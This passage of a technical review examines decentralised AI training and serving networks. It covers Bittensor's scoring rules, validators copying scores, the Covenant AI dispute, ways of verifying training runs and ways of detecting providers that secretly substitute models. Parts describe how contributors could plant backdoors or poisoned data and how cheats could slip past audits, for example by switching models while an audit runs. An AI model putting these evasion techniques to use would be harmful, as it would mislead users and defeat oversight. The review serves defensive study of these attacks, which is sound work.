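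Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake score a contributor 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The network cuts the 0.9 to 0.2 because validators holding only 25% of the stake scored the contributor above 0.2. The contributor gets 0.2, whereas a stake-weighted average would give 0.375. If the validator who gave 0.9 held 60% of the stake instead, that score would stand. The contributor would then get 0.62, because the network does not raise the other validators' lower scores.

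Because the network cuts only high scores, a minority of validators can still harm an honest contributor somewhat by scoring them too low. If validators with 25% of the stake give zero to a contributor who gets 0.4 from all the others, the result drops from 0.4 to 0.3. The validators who gave zero lose their own income from that contributor.

A validator earns more from a contributor if it holds more stake or gives that contributor a higher score, counted after any cut. The validator that gave 0.9 holds 25% of the stake. The cut lowers its share of the validators' income from that contributor from 60% to 25%, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The network averages these shares over time, and the newest share normally makes up 10% of the average.

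These protections assume that honest validators hold most of the stake, and sometimes even a majority is not enough. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants in which honest validators held 60% of the stake. When honest validators agreed closely, the honest side kept its share of the stake if honest contributors did 60% of the useful work. When scores varied by 40% of their average, honest contributors had to do 73% of the work to maintain that share. A hostile group with 40% of the stake and 30% of the useful work could then gain a majority over time, because its earnings add to its stake. Somebody planting a backdoor may be willing to do that much useful work.

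The rule also rewards validators for agreeing, even when they are wrong. If all validators run the same loss test, they will all give a high score to an update with a hidden backdoor. If one validator develops a better test and gives that contributor zero, the contributor still gets paid, and that validator loses income, until validators with most of the stake follow. A network that wants validators to look for backdoors would have to pay for that work separately.

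Yuma Consensus determines only who gets paid. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest stake chose which updates entered the model, so an honest majority could have reduced a bad contributor's pay and its updates could still have entered the model.

### Copied scores

Bittensor publishes validators' scores so that anyone can verify the payments. This also lets a validator copy other validators' scores instead of doing its own testing. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers earned more per token than any single honest validator. They could do so because the network rewards validators whose scores are close to the stake-weighted median. A copier can calculate that median from the published scores, while an honest validator's own measurements will differ from it a little. If copying spreads, a subnet may appear to have ten independent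 validators but depend on the work of one or two.

The usual defence against validators copying each other's scores is commit-reveal. Validators post encrypted scores, and the network publishes them after a delay, so a copier has only old scores to use. Early versions left each validator to reveal its own scores, so it could look at everyone else's first and keep its own hidden if that paid better. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, the current version prevents this by unlocking all scores automatically, using Drand, an outside network that releases the keys on a schedule. As of October 2025, commit-reveal was off by default, and each subnet's owner had to switch it on.

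A delay helps only if the scores change in the meantime. In *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, simulated a copier with 5% of the stake, using about two days of real scores from 30 subnets. In 20 subnets, some delay between 1.2 and 22.8 hours reduced the copier's income per token below the median validator's. In the other ten, none of the tested delays, which went up to about a day, did so.

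Even in the 20 subnets, copying remained worthwhile for people who wanted to be validators without doing the work. They could instead delegate their tokens to an honest validator, who keeps an 18% commission. Delegating would be better only if copying earned less than 82% of the median income, which happened in none of the 30 subnets. The comparison leaves out what honest validators spend on computing, so it probably understates the advantage of copying.

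Gauntlet may be especially exposed to score copying. Its lasting ratings keep the choice of contributors stable, but because they change slowly, copied scores stay useful for longer. Lengthening the delay before scores are published can also lead the network to remove new contributors before their first scores appear, so the subnet's owner has to protect newcomers for longer than the delay.

### Collusion and concentrated stake

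Hiding the scores does not stop validators from agreeing on them privately. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* suggests mixing in occasional tests with known answers, an idea Opentensor left for future work. If one task in 100 is a test, the penalty for failing it has to be about 100 times the gain from cheating once, so validators must put down a deposit large enough to cover it. In Gauntlet, a test could be an update whose effect the organiser has already measured.

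Collusion is easier to organise when fewer people hold the stake. Lui and Sun analysed all 64 active subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake.

These figures include contributors' wallets, and contributors don't need much stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held less, but still 66%, in the median subnet. One owner may have several wallets, which would make the concentration worse, while a large validator may hold tokens for many people who could move them elsewhere. Both authors work at FLock.io, another developer of decentralised AI. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the distribution may have been different when contributors trained Covenant-72B.

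Lui and Sun also conclude that the network rewards stake more than quality. Among contributors, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.5 and 0.8, while the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.1 to 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) This evidence is weaker than the figures on concentration, for two reasons. The measure of performance was based on how far validators agreed, not on an independent test of the work. The formula for contributors' pay also doesn't include their own stake, so some of the correlation between stake and reward may come from successful contributors who keep their earnings as stake.

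As a remedy, Lui and Sun propose counting each wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile of wallet stakes. On the historical data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But those data reflect how people held tokens without a cap. With a cap, a large holder can regain its influence by dividing its tokens among many wallets. Neither caps, which favour division, nor squared payments, which favour concentration, work well unless the network can tell how many people control the identities.

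### Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after *Covenant-72B* was published, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of "punitive actions" and of keeping authority over a supposedly decentralised network, as reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The two men had worked together on the original Gauntlet paper.

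BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports Covenant's claims that its subnets had stopped receiving rewards, that it had lost moderation rights, and that somebody had downgraded its infrastructure without its agreement. Covenant also complained of pressure from conspicuous token sales during the conflict. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed these claims.

Some of the criticism was aimed at Covenant. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* quotes one X user who claimed that Covenant had sold 37,000 TAO tokens, worth over $10 million, and another who alleged that insiders had sold before the announcement. These claims were unverified too. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by the specialist Bittensor outlet TAO Daily, raised the possibility that Covenant's departure was a "rug pull", in which a project's founders cash out and abandon their investors.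 People close to Steeves announced a new model of subnet ownership, in which control would depend more on locked-up tokens. BTC-ECHO took this as a possible sign that the existing ownership rules had been inadequate.

The dispute draws attention to powers outside the scoring system, though it does not prove that Steeves controlled the network. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project After Calling it Decentralization “Theatre”* (2026), three people reportedly managed the shared signing arrangement for network updates. Dare complained that this arrangement did not distribute power in practice. Whoever can change the network's software can change the rules of Yuma Consensus, regardless of how the validators vote. If somebody can suspend a subnet's rewards, as Covenant alleged, contributors can lose their pay for reasons unrelated to their work.

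Covenant itself held a good deal of central power. Lidin and colleagues report that the organisers prepared the training text, reduced the step size when progress stalled, and did the final fine-tuning outside the open network. Dozens of strangers supplied the computing power, but when the Covenant team left, the subnet lost the people who had run the training.

The price of TAO fell by 15% to 20% after the announcement, according to reports from that day. This is also a security problem for a network that pays in tokens, because contributors earn less in ordinary money while a large stake becomes cheaper to buy.

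Anyone could keep using the model whatever the outcome, because Lidin and colleagues had published its final parameters and intermediate copies under an open licence. A network that is still training a model can protect its users in the same way by publishing copies regularly, so that another group can continue from the latest one if the organiser leaves.

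## Checking that training was carried out as declared

Gauntlet's comparison between assigned and random text only hints at whether a contributor did the prescribed work. A network that needs firmer evidence can check the computation itself, provided the contributor declares it precisely enough for someone else to repeat. The declaration has to fix everything that determines the result of a training step:

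$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, d_t, \omega_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters before step $t$, $d_t$ is the text used in that step, and $\omega_t$ is everything else, such as the settings, the random seeds and the optimiser's running averages of earlier corrections. The contributor also publishes hashes of the parameters as training proceeds, which commits it to one record of the training before anyone starts checking.

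To check that a contributor carried out training as declared, the network can have auditors repeat some of the steps, or hire two trainers for the same job and settle any disagreement between them. It can also require a mathematical proof, or rely on a statement signed by the contributor's processor. Repeating the work is harder than it sounds, because two machines rarely get exactly the same result even when both carry out the training as declared.

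### Why honest machines disagree

Processors store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a processor keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1000.4, rounds to 1000, adds 0.4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8 and rounds to 1001.

A graphics processor (GPU) divides long sums among many cores, and how it divides them depends on the number of cores, the memory and the data layout. Two GPUs can therefore follow the same arithmetic standard and still produce results that differ in the last digits. Each training step starts from the previous step's result, so these differences can build up. Comparing hashes is useless when this happens, because a single changed digit produces a completely different hash.

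One remedy is to fix the order of the operations, as the software library RepOps does (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025, *Verde*). Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the cores compute different entries in any order but performs the additions within each entry in a fixed sequence.

This slows training. Training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. The library also handled only one GPU per machine and 32-bit numbers, whereas large training runs use many GPUs and usually shorter numbers. Arun and colleagues compare it with an earlier method that calculates with extra digits, rounds back and records the doubtful rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. That method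 added 20% to 40% to the training time of a GPT-2 model, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step.

The other remedy is to tolerate small differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, ran the same training on ten GPUs, measured how much the honest results differed, and based their limits on those differences. They compare gradients rather than parameters, because some operations that turn a gradient into a parameter change can shrink a deviation. They also compare the differences at many percentiles, since a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few entries.

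With the training set-up held constant, these limits wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. The rate was at most 1.1% when the researchers reused the limits with other datasets, text lengths or GPUs. Limits like these also allow deliberate changes that stay within them. Su and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the limits and tried to steer the model with such changes, but the attack never succeeded. Their check does not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state.

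### Replaying a sample of the steps

Replaying every step takes as much computation as training the model again, so auditors check a random sample of steps. They must draw the sample after the contributor has committed to its results, or the contributor could do only the checked steps properly.

In OVIG, a contributor finishes the job and posts its commitments on a blockchain. A committee then replays randomly chosen stretches of the run, and the contributor gets paid only if all of them pass. In tests with Qwen3, a language model, the system needed 14.3% more computation than unverified training. The method relies on most committee members being honest and on the tolerance having been set honestly. The committee also needs the training data, so the method does not suit contributors who want to keep theirs private.

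To replay a step, an auditor needs the parameters from just before it, and saving them at every step takes an enormous amount of storage. OVIG can instead save them once every 2,000 steps and replay the whole stretch. This cut storage and data transfer by a factor of 1,996, and the tested attacks still failed. But longer stretches make the sampling coarser. A run of 20,000 steps contains only ten stretches, so if all the false steps are in one stretch and the committee checks one, it has a 10% chance of choosing the right one, whether that stretch contains one false step or 44.

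Earlier replay methods were easier to deceive. In Proof-of-Learning, auditors replay the parts of a run in which the parameters changed most, on the assumption that honest steps change them only slightly. Researchers have demonstrated several attacks on Proof-of-Learning, and Zingg and colleagues consider its guarantees too weak.

Proof-of-Training-Steps, from Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, makes each check cheaper. The auditor takes the model from before the step, runs the declared text through it, and recalculates the update only for the last layers. The auditor then measures the distance between the two versions of those layers:

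$$\lVert W_{\text{auditor}} - W_{\text{trainer}} \rVert < \epsilon$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from repeated honest runs. If the trainer secretly used different text, the last layers usually differ noticeably from those in honest runs. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and replaced part of the declared text with poisoned examples. Checking only the final layer revealed the difference in most models when 10% of a batch was poisoned. In Llama-3.2-1B it appeared only at 50%, but checking a few more layers helped.

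A check was up to three times faster than a training step. It ran immediately after the step, so an operator could reject a bad update before anyone built on it. The experiments assumed that trainer and auditor use identical hardware, which is a serious restriction in an open network. The method does not suit the common kind of fine-tuning that leaves the last layers unchanged, and it became less accurate when the auditor checked several steps at once. The check compares only the last layers, so an operator should also replay some steps in full.

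### How much auditing is enough

Suppose auditors replay each step with probability $p$, independently of the others, and recognise every false step they replay. If a contributor falsifies $k$ steps, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a verifier independently replays each training step with probability $p = 0.1$, its chance of catching a contributor is 10% for one false step, 90% for 22 and 99% for 44. Replaying a tenth of the work is therefore very effective against a contributor who routinely skips work, but it will usually miss one who fakes a single step.

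A deposit can make up for the low chance of catching a single false step. Let $g$ be what the contributor gains from the step if nobody notices, and $D$ the deposit it forfeits if somebody does. Cheating loses money on average if $(1-p)g < pD$, or

$$D > \frac{g(1-p)}{p}$$

At $p = 0.1$ the deposit must exceed $9g$. If a skipped step saves \$2 in computing, a deposit of just over \$18 is enough. Cheating more often does not help, because the risk grows faster than the gain. A contributor who submits ten false steps worth $g$ each loses on average if the deposit exceeds $5.4g$.

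| Share of steps replayed | False steps for a 90% chance of detection | False steps for a 99% chance | Deposit needed to deter one false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 99 times the gain |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 9 times the gain |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | equal to the gain |

If auditors recognise only some of the false steps they replay, $p$ has to be multiplied by the share they recognise. An auditor who replays 10% of steps and recognises 90% of the false ones among them has an effective $p$ of 0.09, which raises the deposit to about ten times the gain.

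The deposit deters people who want money from the network, and Su and colleagues state that their design assumes participants who maximise their expected payoff. The size of the deposit should also account for any private benefit a contributor gains from a successful deviation, but the network cannot know how large that benefit is. An attacker who expects \$50,000 from someone outside the network for planting a backdoor would be deterred only by a deposit of more than \$450,000. Honest contributors would have to put down the same amount, and few could. Someone who wants to harm the model's users may be willing to lose the deposit.

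The network has to defend against such people by catching the false steps and undoing them. If planting a backdoor takes 20 false steps, auditing 10% of steps catches at least one 88% of the time. The operator can then restore a copy of the model from before the attack. An attacker who comes back under new names has roughly an even chance of getting through at least once in five attempts, at a cost of four or five deposits. An operator worried about sabotage or backdoors should therefore audit newcomers at a higher rate and hold back new versions of the model until the audits are complete.

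More auditing also means more false alarms. If auditors wrongly reject 0.5% of honest stretches of training and check 100 stretches from an honest contributor, that contributor has a 39% chance of failing at least one check. Before confiscating a deposit, the network should have another auditor repeat the failed check, preferably on a different type of GPU.

### An experiment with 10% auditing

Seddik and colleagues tested this rate of auditing in their 2026 study of how honest training erases backdoors. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. At each of 10,000 steps, a central owner handed the model to one of 100 simulated trainers, half of whom tried to plant a backdoor.

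The backdoor worked 99.5% of the time without auditing and 7.2% of the time when the owner checked 10% of the training steps. The classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 80% with these checks, which added 2.8% to the computing time. The checker was also simulated, and it recognised 90% of the false steps it examined, a figure taken from Proof-of-Training-Steps.

The audits directly stopped only about 9% of the hostile steps. Penalties provided much of the remaining protection. Each time the owner caught a trainer, it cut that trainer's weight in the random draw by 20%, which leaves about 11% of the original weight after ten catches. Honest trainers then take a growing share of the turns, and their training erases what remains of the backdoor.

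In a permissionless network, a penalised trainer could escape the penalty by registering again, unless new identities start with a low weight. The defence also requires hiding the end of training from attackers, which is hard in an open network with a published schedule. The result is encouraging for a small classifier under central control, but nobody has shown that it holds for a large language model, in which backdoors may last longer.

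### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Refereed delegation does not need an auditor who can repeat the training. In Verde, designed by researchers at Gensyn and two other institutions, a client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts their results if they match. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

In a run of 8,000 steps, for example, both trainers might save the model 20 times, once every 400 steps. They send the referee the hashes of these copies, and the referee looks for the first pair that differs. If the trainers agree at step 2,000 but not at step 2,400, they rerun those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which they first disagree and send a hash after each one. By now each trainer has repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the run, and the referee has compared only short hashes.

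The dispute has narrowed to a single step, but that step still involves the whole model. The trainers therefore list all its operations in order, with hashes of the numbers that enter and leave each one. The referee finds the first entry on which the lists differ and settles the matter in one of these ways:

- If the lists name different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the client's description of the model.
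- If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to an earlier hash that both trainers accepted.
- If the inputs agree but the outputs differ, the referee recalculates that one operation.

The recalculation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Most of the overhead falls on the trainers. For a 1-billion-parameter model, two trainers using RepOps on A100s together need about 3.3 times the computation of one trainer working normally, and three need about five times. Saving 20 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model also takes a few hundred gigabytes.

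The client gets the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But if all the trainers submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If one attacker controls a quarter of a large pool of candidates and the client draws two at random, the chance that both belong to the attacker is about 6%. With three trainers it is under 2%. An attacker can improve these odds by using false identities, so the client has to choose trainers who are unlikely to be connected. Trainers who rent machines in the same data centre may also suffer the same fault.

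The method needs exact agreement between machines, so RepOps' limits also apply to it. A network like the one that trained Covenant-72B, whose contributors were expected to use eight GPUs each, could not yet use it. A program on the Ethereum blockchain also could not easily act as referee, because Ethereum has no built-in support for the kind of numbers that training uses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still lists as an open question which methods of this type, where a result is accepted unless someone challenges it, are best suited to training.

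### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a contributor show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs, which can include the training data and the model. Anyone can check the proof in at most a few seconds, so the network doesn't need honest auditors or a second trainer.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main steps. The prover first commits to the parameters, the data and all intermediate results with short codes, so that it cannot change them later. It then has to show that these numbers fit together. In a matrix multiplication $C = AB$, for example, every entry has to satisfy

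$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

The verifier checks these sums without recalculating them, using a procedure called sumcheck. In each round it sends the prover a random number, and the prover's answer halves the number of terms still in question, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A prover with a false sum is extremely unlikely to get random numbers that let it pass. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table agreed beforehand.

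*zkDL* (2023) presented what it describes as the first such proof for training a deep neural network. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to fine-tuning language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Its proof covers the whole training step, but the training changes only small added matrices, called adapters, and leaves the original parameters fixed.

According to Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, proving a single step of this kind takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps one after another would take one and a half to three days. Proving full training would be harder still, because all the parameters change at every step, so the prover could not reuse its commitments to them.

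Proving takes so much computation partly because many proof systems calculate with whole numbers of about 256 bits, while AI processors are built for 8 or 16 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the calculations take up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the prover has to handle one layer at a time. Whole numbers have the advantage that the result does not depend on the order of the additions, but they require the contributor to train with a rounded version of the usual arithmetic.

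A less demanding approach is to prove something about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that a model reaches a claimed loss on text that the auditor chooses, and the computation required doesn't grow with the length of the training. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, proving the operations it covers takes about 131 seconds, a figure obtained by adding separate measurements of single operations on artificial data rather than by timing a complete proof. The certificate is also closer to a test of quality than to a record of the training, and a model with a backdoor could reach the claimed loss too.

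### Signed statements from the processor

Hardware attestation takes much less computing than a proof. Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer certifies. The network checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved training program. If the program also reports hashes of the data and the resulting model, the signed statement links the model to the program and the data.

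Zingg and colleagues point out that hardware attestation only shifts trust from the developer to whoever vouches for the processor, usually its manufacturer. Researchers have shown attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of the hardware limits of the sealed-off areas where it runs. Su and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on these areas staying isolated, and that AI workloads can still be exposed to attacks from the rest of the machine.

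In an open network, the contributor owns the machine that does the training and can open it and spend as long as necessary attacking it. Researchers have published physical attacks on trusted execution environments, and these matter far more here than in a guarded data centre. An owner who extracts a signing key can sign statements about training that never took place, and the network cannot distinguish them from genuine ones. The manufacturer can withdraw a key only after learning that it has been extracted.

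An operator should therefore treat an attestation from a stranger's machine as evidence that cheating would have taken skill and effort, which is enough to deter most lazy contributors. If a successful attack would be worth a lot, the operator should also rerun a sample of the training steps on other machines, or accept attestations only from data centres whose staff have no stake in the result.

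### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines a form of attestation with replay. A recording program runs beside the training program on the trainer's machine. At every step, it takes fingerprints of the parameters, the optimiser's state and the data, and adds them to a signed chain of records in which each record depends on the one before.

Hashing billions of parameters at every step would be slow, so the program first reduces each matrix of parameters $\theta_j$ to a smaller one:

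$$r_j = \theta_j Q_j$$

The columns of $Q_j$ are fixed, perpendicular directions. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to only a few parameters almost certainly alters $r_j$. A change that leaves $r_j$ unchanged has to involve many parameters, which makes it easier to find by replay. In a test on a 100-million-parameter model, they tried to change the model's behaviour while keeping the fingerprint the same, and the check detected every version they report.

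After recording each step, the program uses the record itself to decide at random whether to replay that step. It replays about 1% of steps. An outsider can later verify the whole chain on a single processor core, without repeating the training. In speed tests with models of up to 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The tests covered about 100 million tokens on two GPUs, so they do not show how the system behaves over a long run on many machines.

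In the experiments on undeclared data, the system was nearly certain to detect amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the training run, which makes them easier to detect with a 1% replay rate. The chance of replaying at least one affected step is 92% if 250 undeclared documents fall in 250 different steps, but only 22% if they all fall in 25 steps. An operator who fears a concentrated attack therefore needs a higher replay rate.

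The recording program both chooses and performs the replays, so a trainer who controlled it could certify anything. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract the code or change it without breaking the chain. They call this an engineering assumption, and their formal proofs instead rely on a cryptographically secure link, which would be slower. The assumption is reasonable for their intended use, a public leaderboard of research models, where a cheat gains little. It is much riskier in a network that pays strangers, because every contributor has a copy of the program to study and a financial reason to break it.

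### Comparing the methods

| Method | Extra cost | Largest model shown | What the network has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of sampled steps | 14.3% more computing in OVIG's tests | 1.5 billion parameters with Proof-of-Training-Steps | Most of the auditors, the random draw and the tolerance |
| Replay by a recording program | Up to 19% more time in Training Witnesses | 2 billion parameters | That the trainer cannot forge or alter the program |
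| Refereed delegation | About 3.3 times the computing with two trainers | 1 billion parameters for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | At least one of the trainers, and the referee |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,000 times the length of each step | 13 billion parameters, adapters only | The cryptography and the description of the computation |
| Hardware attestation | Low, but hardware limits the model's size | Small models and fine-tuning | The manufacturer, and the owner's inability to open the processor |

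None of these methods has been demonstrated on a model close to the size of Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. For training at that scale, replaying sampled steps with a tolerance is the most realistic choice, because the amount of computing it needs can be adjusted and it works with different GPUs. But contributors would have to train on prescribed text in a prescribed order, which would rule out the extra text that helped the earlier Bittensor run. Refereed delegation is better suited to smaller jobs that a client can afford to run twice. Proofs make sense for short fine-tuning jobs in which the data must stay private and a mistake would be worse than spending a few days on computing.

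### Faithful training on poisoned data

All of these checks compare the training with its declaration, which includes the data, so faithful training on poisoned text passes them all. An auditor who replays the steps will get the same result and approve it. Two honest trainers in Verde will produce identical models, so the referee will have nothing to examine. A zero-knowledge proof of the same run would be valid, and so would a processor's signature.

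Proof-of-Training-Steps caught poisoned batches because the trainer had declared different batches from the ones it used. If the trainer had declared the poisoned text, the auditor would have trained on it too, and the distance between the two models would have been close to zero. A contributor that can choose its own data can therefore poison the model without falsifying the computation. A network that checks the training must still control who supplies the text and screen that text for poison.

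If somebody later identifies a poisoned document, a chain of records like the one in Training Witnesses can show whether a model trained on it and at which step.

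## Checking the answers a network serves

When contributors run a finished model for users, the users can't tell from the text they get back which model wrote it. A contributor who promised a model with 70 billion parameters could run one with 8 billion, or could keep the large model but compress it by storing each parameter with fewer digits, which engineers call quantisation. The 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each, but only 35 at 4 bits. The contributor could also add instructions to the user's prompt, for example to keep every answer short.

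Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define what a user should be able to expect. For every prompt $x$,

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon$$

Here $M^*(x)$ is the range of answers the promised model would give, with their probabilities, and $S(x)$ is the same for the model actually serving the user. $D$ measures the distance between the two, and $\epsilon$ allows for harmless rounding differences between machines. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one answer isn't enough to tell whether a provider meets this condition.

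Substitution is a practical concern. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers of Llama models, which found that answers at 11 of the 31 access points differed measurably from the original model's. Such a difference can come from deliberate cost-cutting or a mistake in the settings, and either way the user gets the wrong model.

Providers can also bill users for the wrong number of tokens. Reasoning models write hidden tokens before they answer, often more than ten times as many as the answer contains, and users pay for these tokens but can't count them. A method called CoIn checks the count and detects invented reasoning with up to 94.7% success, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

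### How TOPLOC works

In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues at Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, present a check that uses the activations of a model's last layer instead of its text. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token from these activations. A different model, a compressed copy or a changed prompt produces different activations.

While the contributor's machine generates an answer, its software picks out the 128 largest activations from every 32 tokens. Rounding differences between processors rarely change which values are the largest. The software then finds a polynomial $P$ that passes through all of them:

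$$P(i_j) \equiv v_j \qquad j = 1, \ldots, 128$$

Here $i_j$ is the position of the $j$-th large activation and $v_j$ is its value. The sign $\equiv$ means the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. The contributor sends only the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and two more bytes that the validator needs to read the positions.

The records take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A 1,000-token answer needs about 8 kilobytes of records.

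The validator then runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, according to Jaghouar and colleagues. A model has to generate tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it, but the validator already has all the tokens and can process them together.

The validator finds the largest activations in its own calculation, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results with its own values. Each value has a scale (the exponent) and a few digits (the mantissa). The validator counts how many scales disagree and, where they match, calculates the mean and median difference in the digits. It rejects the answer if any of these figures exceeds its limit.

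If the contributor recorded 6.50 at some position and the validator gets 6.53, the difference is harmless, because these are neighbouring values in the 16-bit format that many models use. If the record came from a different model, many of the validator's largest activations will be at positions that the polynomial was not fitted to. The polynomial gives more or less arbitrary numbers at those positions, so many of the scales don't match.

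Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC by changing the model, the prompt or the number format, and by running honest work on different types of processor. TOPLOC detected every change and rejected no honest answer. They acknowledge harder cases, including 8-bit arithmetic and very subtle changes.

Another limit they name is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it. A dishonest contributor could let the small model write the whole answer, then run the answer through the large model once to produce valid records. The activations would be correct for that text, although the large model never chose the words.

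### TOPLOC in use

INTELLECT-2 combined TOPLOC with checks on the model's token sampling. When a model generates text, it assigns most of the tokens a probability close to 1. If a small model wrote the text instead, the large model assigns many of the tokens a low probability, so validators look for a second cluster near 0.

They also check that nobody cut an answer short to save computation. Each answer must either reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.

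Producing the records slowed the contributors' machines by about 1%. Trusted validators checked a random sample of the submitted files, usually within a minute. Contributors who used the wrong parameters lost their deposit and their place, so their software compared a hash of each downloaded model with the published hash before starting work. Otherwise, a damaged download could have made an honest contributor appear to be cheating.

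Prime Intellect used a second version of TOPLOC to produce *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), a dataset of four million answers. Anyone could join without a waiting list. Some of the models were too large for one machine, so the network split them into stages. If the last stage's output passed the check, the validator accepted the whole chain's work. If it failed, the validator replayed the stages one by one and penalised the first contributor whose output was wrong. The new version also checked the random choices made while writing the answers, which prevents much of the cheating with small models.

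According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 graphics processors took part, and the network wrongly penalised contributors 37 times, or for 0.000925% of the answers. Checking an answer typically took a twenty-fifth of the computing needed to write it. These are the company's own figures. They indicate that honest contributors were rarely penalised, but they don't include the share of dishonest answers that got through, so it is unclear how well the system caught cheats.

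Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025, *INTELLECT-3*) trained the company's next large model on a cluster of 512 processors that they managed themselves. Because they did not depend on strangers' machines, the model adds no evidence on this point.

A user who relies on TOPLOC has to trust the validator, and *VeriLLM* (2025) criticises the method for bringing back a central authority. Users could do the check themselves only if they had the model's parameters and a processor large enough to run it, and most people who pay for answers have neither.

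### Other ways to detect a substitute

The network can instead have a second contributor answer the same question. This at least doubles the computing, and honest answers are sure to match only if both contributors use the same random seed and round numbers the same way, since one different token can change every token after it. TOPLOC avoids most of this trouble by running the model once over the finished answer, so it is the better choice wherever a trusted validator has the parameters.

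Some tests need only the ordinary interface, but they are much weaker. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their compressed copies. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Earlier work had reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart, and 80% in telling larger from smaller models of the same family. A user can therefore hope to notice a completely different model, but not an 8-bit copy of the right one.

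Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. Models often named their model family but got their size or number format right less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name.

A more careful approach compares many answers from the provider with answers from a trusted copy. One such test used about ten answers per prompt and had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real difference about three times in four. Cai and colleagues found that its power against 8-bit copies of smaller models was below 20% and usually near 5%. The test also wrongly flags 5% of honest providers, so it usually flags providers serving these copies about as often as honest ones.

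*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The user generates several answers to the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model, scores them together with the provider's answer, and notes where the provider's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts. If they cluster at one end, the provider is probably using a different model. Asking each question only once also makes the audit harder for the provider to notice.

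A provider that recognises an audit can switch to the real model until the audit ends. It can also use the substitute for only some requests. If it uses the substitute for one request in five, the difference between its answers and the real model's is only a fifth as large as it would be with full substitution, and a test may need about 25 times as many answers to detect it.

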